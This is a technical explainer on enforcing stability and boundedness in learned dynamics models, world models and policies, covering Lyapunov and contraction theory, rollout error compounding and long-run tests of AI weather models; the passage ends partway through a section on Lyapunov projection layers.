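# Enforcing stability and bounded behaviour in learned world models and policies

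## What do stability and boundedness mean for a learned model or policy?

A dynamics model predicts how the state of a system will change. For a pendulum, the state is an angle and an angular velocity; for the atmosphere, it is a field of temperatures, pressures and winds. Where the physics is unknown or too slow to compute, engineers train a neural network on recordings of the system. They then run the model in a rollout, feeding each prediction back in as the next input, often for many more steps than any recording contains. A policy, the function that chooses an action from the state, also runs in a loop, because each action changes the state used to choose the next one. Errors in these loops can compound until the state grows without limit, drifts away from anything the real system does, or freezes. Control engineers have studied the same failures in physical machines for over a century,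 and most methods for preventing them in learned models start from the definitions used in control theory.

### The model, the policy and the closed loop

In discrete time a dynamics model has the form

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),$$

where $x$ is the state vector and $u$ the input, which in robotics is usually the action. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, add an output $y(t) = g(x(t), u(t))$, the part of the system that a sensor reads. The continuous-time form is $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$. Here $f$ gives the rate of change, and a numerical solver turns it into steps. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, work mostly in this form.

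When the observations are camera images, the model does not receive the state directly. A latent world model uses an encoder to compress each image into a vector, the latent state. A predictor then advances that vector in time, and a decoder can turn the result back into an image. Manek and Kolter built such a model to generate video textures. *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) omits the decoder and scores each prediction against the encoding of the frame that actually followed. In both cases, a guarantee about the predictor applies only to the latent vector, which can stay inside a modest ball and still reach a region where the encoder never places a real image.

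Substituting a policy $u(t) = \pi(x(t))$ into the model gives the closed-loop system $x(t+1) = f(x(t), \pi(x(t)))$, which has no free input, so its stability depends on both the model and the policy. For example, the system $x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)$ diverges from any nonzero state when $u = 0$, but the policy $u = -0.5x$ turns it into $x(t+1) = 0.7x(t)$, which converges to zero. A policy can also destabilize a stable system. The policy $u = 0.5x$ turns $x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t)$ into $x(t+1) = 1.3x(t)$.

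### Staying bounded

The weakest useful property is boundedness, which means that a trajectory satisfies $\|x(t)\| \le R$ at all times for some number $R$. Researchers often call such a trajectory "stable" too. Manek and Kolter informally describe stability as a tendency to remain in a bounded set, although they enforce a much stronger property.

Boundedness guarantees almost nothing about accuracy. A model that always predicts zero is bounded. A standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations is also bounded, since a sigmoid maps any number into a fixed interval, but Manchester and colleagues point out that the network can be chaotic within that interval. In a chaotic system, the gap $\delta x$ between two nearby trajectories grows exponentially while it is small, roughly as $\|\delta x(t)\| \approx e^{\lambda t}\|\delta x(0)\|$ with a positive exponent $\lambda$. Measuring the starting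 state ten times more precisely therefore extends a useful forecast by only $\ln 10/\lambda$, about $2.3/\lambda$.

Chaos and instability are different. *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity* (Tang, Sapsis and Azizan, 2024) illustrates this with a textbook example, $\dot{x} = x$. Its trajectories separate exponentially, as they do in a chaotic system, but it is not chaotic because every trajectory that starts away from zero goes to infinity and never returns. A chaotic system of the kind studied in the paper keeps its trajectories in a bounded region and mixes them there. A model of such a system can still get the long-run statistics right when it cannot predict the path, but only if its rollouts stay bounded long enough to collect those statistics.

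An absorbing set is a stronger demand, because one region must serve all starting points. Li, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems*, define it as a bounded set $E$ with the following property: for any bounded collection of starting states there is a time after which every trajectory from the collection is in $E$ and stays there. They call a system with such a set dissipative. One inequality that ensures it is

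$$\tfrac{1}{2}\frac{d}{dt}\|x\|^2 \le \alpha - \beta\|x\|^2, \qquad \alpha \ge 0,\ \beta > 0.$$

Whenever $\|x\|^2$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$, the right-hand side is negative and the state moves inward. Integrating gives $\|x(t)\|^2 \le e^{-2\beta t}\|x(0)\|^2 + \alpha/\beta$, so every trajectory eventually enters and stays in any ball around the origin with radius slightly larger than $\sqrt{\alpha/\beta}$. Tang and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that trajectories approach the set in the limit. *ECO* (2025), a method for learning chaotic partial differential equations, also uses "dissipative" for systems whose trajectories end up in a bounded region. It aims to rule out finite-time blow-up.

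Inside the absorbing set, the state can come to rest, cycle or move chaotically. The set may also be too large to be useful, because a ball a hundred times wider than the data satisfies the definition as well as a tight one does.

### Settling at an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a state $x^*$ that the dynamics leave unchanged, $f(x^*) = x^*$. We can shift the coordinates to put it at zero. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) defines the equilibrium as stable if for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that a trajectory starting within $\delta$ of zero stays within $\epsilon$ of it forever. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable in this sense because a small push causes only a small swing, even though the swing never dies out.

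Asymptotic stability adds that nearby trajectories converge to the equilibrium, but it sets no rate, so convergence might take a million steps. Exponential stability adds a rate by requiring $\|x(t)\| \le m\|x(0)\|e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. The constant $m$ can be well above one, so the deviation may grow before it shrinks. None of the three guarantees that the model settles in the right place. For example, a model of a room's temperature can be exponentially stable and converge to 40 degrees even if the real room settles at a much lower temperature.

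All of these properties have local and global versions. For example, the map $x(t+1) = x(t)^2$ has an equilibrium at zero. From 0.9 the state goes to 0.81, then 0.656, and on to zero, but from 1.1 it goes to 1.21, then 1.46, and diverges. Zero is asymptotically stable, but only starting points between −1 and 1 lead to it, and these make up its region of attraction. A global guarantee covers every starting state, so, as Bof and colleagues note, a system with a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium has no other equilibrium. A model with this guarantee therefore can't correctly represent a toggle switch, which rests in two positions.

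### Lyapunov's condition

Checking these definitions directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories for an infinite time. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov replaced that with a check on single steps. Take a continuous function $V$ with $V(0) = 0$ and $V(x) > 0$ everywhere else. In discrete time the condition is

$$V(f(x)) - V(x) < 0 \quad \text{for all } x \ne 0,$$

and in continuous time, with a differentiable $V$, it is

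$$\dot{V}(x) = \nabla V(x)^{\top} f(x) < 0 \quad \text{for all } x \ne 0.$$

The equilibrium is stable if $V$ never rises and asymptotically stable if $V$ strictly falls. Global asymptotic stability also requires $V$ to grow without bound as $\|x\|$ does.

For a level $c$, the sublevel set is the set of all states with $V(x) \le c$. If the trajectory starts there, then $V(x(1)) \le V(x(0)) \le c$, then $V(x(2)) \le V(x(1)) \le c$, and so on, so the state never leaves. If $V$ grows in every direction, the set is bounded and so is the trajectory. Making $c$ small makes the set small, which gives stability in the sense above. If the condition has been checked only on part of the state space, a discrete-time proof needs the entire sublevel set to lie within that part, because a discrete step can jump from one piece of the set to another, while a continuous trajectory has to cross the set's edge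 to get out.

If $V$ falls at a minimum rate, the state also converges to zero. Suppose $V(x) - V(f(x)) \ge \epsilon\|x\|^2$, the condition Manchester and colleagues use. Summing over time gives $\sum_t \|x(t)\|^2 \le V(x(0))/\epsilon$, and because this sum is finite, $x(t)$ must go to zero. In continuous time, Manek and Kolter require $\dot{V} \le -\alpha V$ with $\alpha > 0$, which makes $V$ decay at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$. If $V$ also lies between two positive multiples of $\|x\|^2$, the system is exponentially stable.

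For a worked case take $x(t+1) = 0.8x(t)$ and $V(x) = x^2$. Then

$$V(0.8x) - V(x) = 0.64x^2 - x^2 = -0.36x^2,$$

which is negative everywhere except at zero. From 10 the state goes to 8, 6.4 and 5.12, while $V$ falls from 100 to 64, 41 and 26.

Adding a constant input of 1 changes the system to $x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 1$. Starting from zero, the state goes to 1, 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95. An equilibrium must satisfy $x^* = 0.8x^* + 1$, so $x^* = 5$, and the full solution is $x(t) = 5 + 0.8^t(x(0) - 5)$. Every trajectory is still bounded, but now converges to 5. The old function $V = x^2$ no longer proves stability at zero, because it rises from 0 to 1 in one step from $x = 0$, while $(x-5)^2$ falls by 36% at every step. A Lyapunov function applies to one equilibrium under one input, and in a learned model that receives actions, the input and the equilibrium are rarely fixed.

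A weaker version of the idea still holds if the push varies but never exceeds 1 in size. The next state then has magnitude at most $0.8|x| + 1$, which is smaller than $|x|$ exactly when $|x| > 5$. So $x^2$ decreases whenever $x$ is outside the interval from −5 to 5, no step from inside the interval leaves it, and any slightly larger interval is an absorbing set. Tang and colleagues prove the continuous-time counterpart. If $V$ never increases outside a sublevel set, trajectories that enter the set cannot leave. If $V$ also strictly decreases outside the set and grows without bound in every direction, all trajectories converge to the set.

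### Contraction, and what inputs do

Contraction drops the equilibrium and compares trajectories with each other. In Manchester and colleagues' definition a model is contracting if, for any two initial states $a$ and $b$ and the same input sequence,

$$\|x^a(t) - x^b(t)\| \le K\alpha^t\|a - b\|, \qquad K > 0,\ 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

The running example contracts with $K = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.8$ under any push, since the push cancels in the difference between two trajectories. It can still keep moving indefinitely. For example, if the push keeps alternating between +1 and −1, every trajectory ends up alternating between about 0.56 and −0.56. Contraction is useful for prediction because starting states are seldom known exactly, and the error from a wrong guess fades over time.

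Whether contraction is desirable depends on the system. A frictionless pendulum released from a large angle keeps swinging wider than one released from a small angle, and a contracting model erases this difference. Yalovetzky and colleagues describe how contraction can arise unintentionally. A shrinkage of 1% per step is barely visible over the eight steps on which they train ($0.99^8 \approx 0.92$), but over fifty steps it leaves only about 0.6 of the original spread. With the encoder held fixed, both unconstrained predictors they tested shrank the rollouts in all five simulated environments. Observing contraction does not prove that a model is contracting. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026), which measures the effect in latent world models, warns against treating its score as a certificate of stability for deployment.

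The definition of contraction gives both trajectories the same input. Real inputs include disturbances, and for those the standard notion is input-to-state stability, which *Combining Robust Control and Machine Learning for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2023) writes in discrete time as

$$\|x(k)\| \le \alpha(\|w\|) + \beta(\|x(0)\|, k).$$

Here $w$ is the disturbance, $\alpha$ is now a function that increases from zero with the size of the disturbance, and $\beta$ decays to zero as the step count $k$ grows. The effect of the initial state therefore fades, leaving a bound that depends only on the disturbance. In the running example, the bound is $0.8^k|x(0)| + 5\max|w|$. The inequality does not require the gain to be small, so a factor of 5,000 in place of 5 would also satisfy it.

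A system that converges to zero when its input is zero can still grow without bound under a bounded input. The system $x(t+1) = (0.8 + u(t))\,x(t)$ converges to zero from any starting state if $u = 0$, but grows by 30% a step if $u$ is held at 0.5. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) gives a case closer to engineering practice, in which a recurrent network is combined with a state that accumulates the gap between a reference and the network's output. If the output can never reach the reference, the accumulated state goes to infinity even though the reference is constant.

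Incremental input-to-state stability combines the two ideas. It requires that the distance between any two trajectories, which may start in different states and receive different inputs, eventually fall below a function of the largest difference between their inputs. *Stability of discrete-time feed-forward neural networks in NARX configuration* (2020) states this property for neural models that predict from past inputs and outputs. The property implies ordinary input-to-state stability, which implies that states stay bounded when inputs are bounded. *Learning Stable Controlled Dynamical Systems via Input-Contraction Neural Differential Models* (2026) derives conditions on the parameters under which a continuous-time neural model with time-varying actions contracts despite bounded disturbances.

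### The other sense of "dissipative"

Control engineers use "dissipative" for something else, following Jan Willems, whose two papers on the subject Hughes and Branford (2021), in *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis*, review. Willems considered a system with inputs and outputs, a supply rate $s(u, y)$ that measures what flows in from outside, and a non-negative storage function $V$ of the state. The system is dissipative with respect to that supply rate if storage never rises by more than the supply. *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates* (2026) gives the discrete-time form:

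$$V(x(t+1)) - V(x(t)) \le s(u(t), y(t)).$$

Choosing $s$ proportional to $u^{\top}y$ gives a passive system, which cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received. In an electric circuit, $u^{\top}y$ is the power supplied. Choosing $s = \gamma^2\|u\|^2 - \|y\|^2$ instead limits the system's gain, the factor by which it amplifies its input, to at most $\gamma$.

Neither sense of "dissipative" implies the other. The system $\dot{x} = u$ with output $y = x$ is passive, because the storage $x^2/2$ changes at the rate $xu = uy$. But it has no absorbing set, since its state stays wherever it starts when there is no input and grows without bound under a nonzero constant input. Conversely, $\dot{x} = -x + u$ with output $y = -x$ has an absorbing set when $u = 0$ but is not passive. Here, "dissipative" alone therefore means having an absorbing set, and Willems's sense is written "dissipative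 with respect to a supply rate".

### How much a map can stretch

Many methods limit how far $f$ can pull two states apart in one step. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $L$ with $\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\|x - y\|$ for all pairs, either on some region (local) or everywhere (global). After $t$ steps, two trajectories under the same inputs are at most $L^t$ times as far apart as they began. If $L < 1$ for every input, the model contracts. For a matrix $A$, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $A$ lengthens any vector. The linear system $x(t+1) = Ax(t)$ is asymptotically stable exactly when the spectral radius of $A$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one.

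The radius never exceeds the norm, but it can be much smaller. Manchester and colleagues use the pair

$$A_a = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_b = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrices $A_a$ and $A_b$ both have spectral radius 0.5 and spectral norm about 2.06. Under $A_a$ alone, the vector $(0, 1)$ doubles in length before it decays, going to $(2, 0)$, then $(1, 0)$, then $(0.5, 0)$. The example was originally chosen because the average of the two matrices is unstable, with spectral radius 1.25, which makes the set of stable matrices awkward to search. Alternating the two produces even faster growth. $A_a$ takes $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$ and $A_b$ takes that to $(0, 4)$, so the vector grows fourfold every two steps. A nonlinear model behaves like a different matrix near each state, so eigenvalues below one in magnitude at every state do not guarantee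 that it is stable. A norm below one at every state does, provided the same norm is used throughout and its values stay a fixed margin below one.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard. If the activations have slope at most one, the product of the layers' spectral norms gives a simple upper bound, but it can be very loose.

### Three ways to impose a property

"Stable" also describes a training run whose loss and gradients do not explode, but a model trained this way can still behave unstably when it is run over time. Tang and colleagues report that training recurrent networks on chaotic data can produce unbounded gradients. Reservoir computers, a simpler kind of recurrent model, help avoid that problem, but they can still blow up in finite time when a rollout reaches a state unlike any in the training data.

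Researchers have three ways to give a trained model one of the properties defined above. They can build the property into the model's structure so that it holds for any weights. Manek and Kolter's model, for example, is stable with random weights, before training. Researchers can also add a penalty to the training loss, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. Li and colleagues do this by sampling states from a shell around the data and training the model to move them inward. A third option is to try to prove the property after training, either by having a solver search a region exhaustively for violations or by computing guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs there, which takes less computation.

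The three are combined in practice. Li and colleagues add a hard constraint to their penalty far from the data. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses the bounds during training, and trains the controller together with the metric in which the closed loop contracts, with the aim of obtaining a proof.

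## Why do learned models diverge when they run on their own predictions?

Engineers usually train a dynamics model on single steps. Each training example pairs a recorded state with the state that followed it, and the loss measures the difference between the predicted and recorded next states. In a rollout, the model takes its own predictions as inputs, so every input after the first already carries some error. The error later in the rollout depends on how much new error each step adds and how much the model amplifies the existing error.

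### How one-step errors add up

Let $F$ be the true system and $f$ the model, started from the same state and given the same actions. Write $x(t)$ for the true state, $\hat{x}(t)$ for the predicted one and $E_t$ for the distance between them. Adding and subtracting $f(x(t))$ gives

$$E_{t+1} \le \|f(\hat{x}(t)) - f(x(t))\| + \|f(x(t)) - F(x(t))\| \le L E_t + e.$$

The first term is the old error after one pass through the model, which stretches it by at most the Lipschitz constant $L$. The second is the new error, at most $e$. Starting from $E_0 = 0$, the bound goes $e$, then $e(1+L)$, then $e(1+L+L^2)$, and after $h$ steps

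$$E_h \le e\,\frac{1-L^h}{1-L},$$

or simply $he$ when $L = 1$.

If each step adds an error of at most $e = 0.01$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L = 0.9$, the total error never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. After 100 steps, the error can reach 1 with $L = 1$ and about 1,378 with $L = 1.1$. Improving one-step accuracy helps little when $L = 1.1$, because keeping the error after 100 steps to 0.1 would require a one-step error nearly 14,000 times smaller.

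*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proved this bound for models with random transitions, with error measured as a distance between probability distributions. It also showed that the error can equal the bound for deterministic linear models. For example, if the true system is $x \mapsto 1.1x$, the model is $x \mapsto 1.1x + 0.01$, and both start at zero, the true state stays at zero while the model's state reaches 1,378 after 100 steps.

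The derivation above uses the model's constant $L$ and needs the one-step error $e$ at true states. Adding and subtracting $F(\hat{x}(t))$ instead gives the same formula with the true system's constant, but then $e$ must bound the error at the states the model visits. Asadi and colleagues assume that $e$ holds at every state, so both versions apply and they take the smaller constant. Engineers rarely have such a bound. Held-out recordings measure the error only at true states, so an error estimated from them can be used only with the model's constant, even when the real machine is known to be stable.

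The bound is also only an upper limit, so a rollout can blow up when $L > 1$ but doesn't have to. A chaotic system has $L > 1$, and so does any good model of it, yet both can stay bounded. The error then stops growing once the predicted and true states differ as much as two states picked at random from the system's history. Other features of a network can also limit growth. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), the model predicts the change in state, and layer normalisation caps the length of each change by rescaling the hidden features to a standard size. The distance a rollout can travel is still unbounded, but it grows linearly with the number of steps rather than exponentially.

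*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) measured both terms in 29 networks trained on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaos in space and time. In place of $L$ it used the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one. The two networks that predicted the next state directly amplified small errors by about 5 to 6% a step, roughly 500 times the equation's own rate per unit time. Within a few hundred steps, their forecasts were no better than chance. The other 27 predicted a rate of change and passed it to a numerical integrator. Their eigenvalues were almost exactly one, and over the first hundred or so steps the error after $p$ steps was close to $p$ times the one-step error, matching the formula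 for $L = 1$.

That result comes partly from how the integrator is constructed. With a time step of 0.001, it computes the old state plus a small correction, so its eigenvalues lie near one even if the network has learned the wrong dynamics. Low amplification was also not enough to keep predictions accurate, since one network with eigenvalues near one but a larger one-step error had drifted to chance level by 10,000 steps.

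When the state has several parts, their errors can feed each other. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied models whose state is a graph, such as a set of software tools and the links between them. If the model also predicts the links, an error in a node disturbs the links, and the wrong links then disturb other nodes. Song and Cai put the four sensitivities into a matrix,

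$$B = \begin{pmatrix} L_X & L_A \\ M_X & M_A \end{pmatrix},$$

where the top row gives the effect of node and link errors on the next nodes, and the bottom row their effect on the next links. The spectral radius of $B$ takes the place of $L$. Suppose nodes and links each shrink their own errors by 10% a step, so $L_X = M_A = 0.9$, and each passes 0.2 of its error to the other. The spectral radius is then 1.1, and two parts that would each forget their errors amplify them together.

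Their experiments show that such bounds can fail to predict divergence. For fixed links, they estimated an amplification factor by multiplying the graph's spectral radius by the norms of the network's layers. On fully connected graphs of 50 nodes the factor was 224.9 and none of three runs diverged, while on scale-free graphs, which have a few highly connected hubs, it was 24.3 and all three diverged. A likely reason is that the factor uses the undivided links, whereas the paper's graph convolution divides each link by the sizes of the neighbourhoods at its two ends, which brings every graph's spectral radius to one. The simulator with fixed links also tended to damp errors, and for most architectures the median error was lower after 32 steps than after one. With changing links the training regime mattered more, and after 32 steps models trained on fixed links had about 11 times the error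 of models trained on changing ones.

### Leaving the training data

So far $e$ has been a constant. In a trained network it is small near the training data and can be anything elsewhere, and a rollout with some error in it is already slightly off the data. The effect is easy to add to the recurrence. Suppose the one-step error rises with the distance from the true trajectory, from $e$ on it to $e + cE_t$ at distance $E_t$. The version with the true system's constant $L_F$ then becomes

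$$E_{t+1} \le (L_F + c)E_t + e.$$

With $L_F = 0.95$ and $e = 0.01$, the error stays below 0.2 if $c = 0$. If $c = 0.1$, the combined factor $L_F + c$ is 1.05, and the bound on the error after 100 steps is about 26. The real system is stable in both cases, and a test on recorded states would give the same $e$.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on recorded data and running it on its own predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces this problem through planning, video prediction and video generation, and concludes that it is not eliminated by any of the known remedies, which include adding noise in training, denoising and using losses over several steps. Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations*, describe a related weakness that would remain even if rollouts were perfect. As greenhouse gases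 change the climate, the real system moves away from the training data.

Latent world models have the same gap, and the same inequality holds for distances in the latent space. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, point out that such models learn mostly from short predictions, while a planner ranks action sequences by where long rollouts end. They trained a model on its own multi-step predictions and added a second objective that teaches it whether one state is reachable from another within a given number of steps. On a navigation task with a wall, success rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. That comparison combined the two changes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better rollouts.

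*SkyJEPA* (2026), a latent model for quadrotors, measures the effect of recursion more directly. Its compounding ratio divides the error of a free-running rollout by the error of the same model when it gets the true state at every step, so a value above one means that running on its own predictions increases the error. The ratio was lower for the latent model than for one that predicted the physical state directly. Latent models can still diverge, though. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) tested a latent model in the style of LeWorldModel, a compact model trained without image reconstruction, on robot manipulation. Its predictions looked much like those of two alternatives early in the rollouts, but by step 100 they were badly corrupted in all three trajectories shown.

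### Fine detail

Neural networks also fit some parts of a state much worse than others. Any field, such as a map of air pressure, is a sum of waves, and networks learn the long waves first and the short ones badly or never. Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, derive this spectral bias for a network with one hidden layer. The training signal at wavenumber $k$ (the number of waves across the domain, up to a constant) is roughly proportional to

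$$A(k)\,e^{-\pi |k|/(2|w|)},$$

where $A(k)$ is the remaining error at that wavenumber and $w$ a weight in the hidden layer. With $w = 1$ and equal errors, the signal at $k = 10$ is over a million times weaker than at $k = 1$. In a turbulent flow the short waves also carry little energy, so $A(k)$ is small there from the start. The usual accuracy scores depend mostly on the long waves and hardly register the loss.

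In a turbulent flow, waves of different lengths exchange energy, so an error in the short waves later reaches the long ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that a model that predicts too much energy blows up, while one that predicts too little stays bounded but smooths out the flow. *StretchCast* (2026) describes such smoothing as a common risk in purely data-driven weather models. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call spectral bias the universal cause of instability, but they also report that the weather model GraphCast becomes unstable even though its spectral bias stays constant, and they suspect another mechanism there.

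Ainslie and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2023 paper, have since narrowed the claim. In their networks, the short-wave error during a rollout matched the error newly added at each step, and they saw no sign that the recursion amplified short waves more than long ones. They could test this only on networks with a built-in integrator, which amplify errors very little in any direction. They also found that spectral bias can protect a model from instability. For the exact equation, the time step multiplied by the sensitivity at the shortest waves is about 1,000, so the simplest integrator would blow up at once. For the trained networks, the product was about 0.001 because they had not learned those waves well.

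### Nine weather models over two years

The most thorough evidence comes from weather models, because several groups have released theirs and there are fifty years of records to compare them with. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of these models for two years from 1 January 2021. Each run took 2,920 six-hour steps, whereas the models are normally judged on forecasts of up to 15 days. They compared the runs with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that had also supplied the training data.

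The paper separates three kinds of failure: blow-up, loss of seasons, and drift. Blow-up is exponential growth of the highest or lowest value on the globe, and the paper dates it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of that value over 30-day windows. A model loses its seasons when the energy in waves longer than 5,000 km differs too much from ERA5 for at least 45 days, with the range over 1990 to 2019 as the reference. Drift is a gradual departure from realistic values. It is the least clearly defined of the three because the paper has no specific measure for it. A separate ratio compares the energy in waves shorter than 250 km with ERA5 at the end of the rollout, or just before a blow-up.

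The table gives the range that Lehmann and colleagues report across up to nine variables, including temperature, wind, pressure and humidity.

| Model | Type of network | Days to blow-up | Days to loss of seasons | Short-wave energy (ERA5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | transformer | over 730 | over 730 | 0.1 to 2.3 |
| SFNO | spherical Fourier operator | over 730 | over 730 | 0.1 to 5.6 |
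| DLESyM | convolutional, recurrent | over 730 | over 730 | 0.03 to 0.1 |
| Pangu | transformer | over 730 | 181 to over 730 | 0.02 to 1.2 |
| AIFS | graph transformer | 16 to over 730 | 377 to 599 | 0.2 to 12 |
| GraphCast | graph network | 274 to 470 | 107 to over 725 | 0.7 to 300 |
| GenCast | diffusion | 71 to over 725 | 79 to 105 | 1 to 10 million |
| FuXi | transformer | 10 to over 725 | 56 to 323 | 0.7 to 300,000 |
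| FourCastNet | Fourier operator | 8 to 9 | 60 to 64 | 1 to 900,000 |

Neither model size nor network type explains the order of the models in the table. FuXi, the largest with 4.7 billion parameters, blows up in most variables, while DLESyM, the smallest with 3.5 million, doesn't, although it supplies only two of the nine variables. The three models labelled as transformers are in different parts of the table. The result for humidity near the top of the modelled atmosphere is also uncertain for the best models, Aurora and SFNO. The main results show no loss of seasons in either model, but averages over five starting dates show a loss at about 311 days for Aurora and 391 for SFNO.

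In GraphCast and AIFS, the instability began when the models created too much energy in short waves, and it then spread to medium waves. Ainslie and colleagues didn't find this amplification in their integrator networks. The instability was local at first, so planet-wide waves could keep their seasonal cycle while temperatures in one region diverged. Blur, by contrast, came mainly from the single-step prediction, since most stable models were about as blurred after two years as after two days. Humidity in the middle atmosphere was an exception, with short-wave energy falling to between 0.1 and 0.4 of its initial value in Aurora, SFNO and Pangu.

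### What the models do with noise

Lehmann and colleagues then added random noise to the starting state, as large as each variable's normal variation, and compared the result with a clean rollout. The gap between the two grew exponentially from early on in GraphCast but levelled off in Aurora, SFNO and Pangu. Aurora and SFNO turned the noisy fields back into realistic weather, whereas Pangu removed noise but ended in unrealistic fields. DLESyM amplified the noise quickly yet never blew up, so denoising can't be the only route to stability. With noise ten times stronger, SFNO's gap also diverged, while Aurora's still levelled off.

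Aurora even recovered when a picture of a cat replaced all the weather fields, producing plausible weather within about 50 steps. A cat is about as far from the training data as an input can be, so this counts against the simplest account of distribution shift, in which a state unlike the training data leads to ever stranger ones. Recovery seems to depend on whether the model's steps lead back towards familiar states. Aurora's did as long as its fixed maps of land, soil and terrain were intact, but the rollouts degenerated when the researchers randomised those maps.

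The gap between the noisy and clean rollouts first shrank as the noise faded, then widened over the first ten days as their weather diverged. This kind of recovery therefore isn't contraction, in which the rollouts would have kept approaching each other. Five rollouts of Aurora from pure noise also stayed distinct, with a spread close to that of real weather at the surface but about three times too small higher up. Aurora and SFNO didn't replay stored sequences either, since their states were hardly closer to the nearest training example than to the second nearest.

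### Which design choices matter

To find out why Aurora is stable, Lehmann and colleagues trained smaller versions of it, with 113 million parameters, and changed one component at a time. Few of the changes affected stability. The model stayed stable with different attention windows, patch sizes and normalisation, with 3 atmospheric levels instead of 13, and without the fixed maps, provided it had been trained without them.

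Removing the date from the input didn't make the rollout blow up either, but the seasons disappeared. Cutting the network to 21 million parameters also removed the realistic seasonal cycle. When given January weather labelled as June, Aurora and AIFS both moved to June weather within days. Part of Aurora's seasonal realism therefore comes from the date that the user supplies at every step.

Climate emulators can run for decades, and they use coarser grids and sometimes longer time steps than weather models, so coarseness might explain their stability. The researchers trained four versions, pairing grids of 0.25° and 1.5° with time steps of 6 and 24 hours. None blew up in four years. Both 24-hour versions kept a seasonal cycle in surface temperature throughout, while the 6-hour versions lost it after 381 days on the fine grid and 244 on the coarse one, by a criterion the researchers call conservative.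 The fine-grid versions built up too much short-wave energy, the 24-hour one more than the 6-hour one, but stayed bounded. The coarsest version, at 1.5° and 24 hours, had the most accurate seasonal cycle.

A coarse grid is therefore unnecessary for avoiding blow-up, at least in this architecture. The longer step may help partly because it gives errors fewer chances to accumulate, since four years take 1,460 steps of 24 hours but 5,840 steps of 6 hours. Similarly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that the version of Pangu with a 1-hour step blew up and the version with a 24-hour step didn't.

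One-step error fell steadily during training, but it correlated only moderately with the accuracy of the seasonal cycle, so it was a poor guide to long-run behaviour. The small versions of Aurora matched the seasonal accuracy of the full 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### Bounded and wrong

Pangu never blows up in the two-year test, but it ends in a global state that no longer changes. Lehmann and colleagues think it stops changing because it receives no date as input. The model that always predicts zero also passes the blow-up test, so avoiding blow-up is only a minimal success for a long rollout.

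A model can produce realistic individual maps and still get the long-term average wrong. In tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the 24-hour version of Pangu and a later version of FourCastNet produced maps that looked like real weather even after years of simulation. But averaged over ten years, Pangu's high-altitude winds near the equator were far too strong, in a region where the observed mean is close to zero.

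A model that gets the seasons right can still get temperature extremes wrong. Over ten-year rollouts, Aurora and DLESyM made hot extremes too mild and cold extremes too warm, while SFNO's errors varied by region. Over the first four years, the three models usually produced too few hot events, with counts between 0.7 and 1.1 times those in ERA5.

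## How can a learned model be made to settle at an equilibrium?

A damped pendulum swings for a while and then hangs still. A network trained on recordings of it can closely match every recorded step but still speed up in a long rollout or come to rest at the wrong angle. Checking that such a network is stable after training requires finding a Lyapunov function for the learned dynamics, which is hard. Manek and Kolter avoid this search by training the dynamics and a Lyapunov function $V$ together. A final layer corrects any velocity that would make $V$ fall too slowly.

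### The projection layer

A free network $\hat f$ proposes a velocity at the state $x$. A second network computes $V(x)$, and automatic differentiation gives its gradient. The model has to satisfy $\nabla V^{\top} f \le -\alpha V$. At a fixed $x$, the velocities that do so fill a half-space, bounded by a plane perpendicular to $\nabla V$. A proposal inside the half-space passes through unchanged, and the layer moves any other proposal to the nearest point on the plane:

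$$f(x) = \hat f(x) - \nabla V(x)\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\nabla V(x)^{\top}\hat f(x) + \alpha V(x)\big)}{\|\nabla V(x)\|^2}.$$

The function ReLU returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise, so the formula covers both cases.

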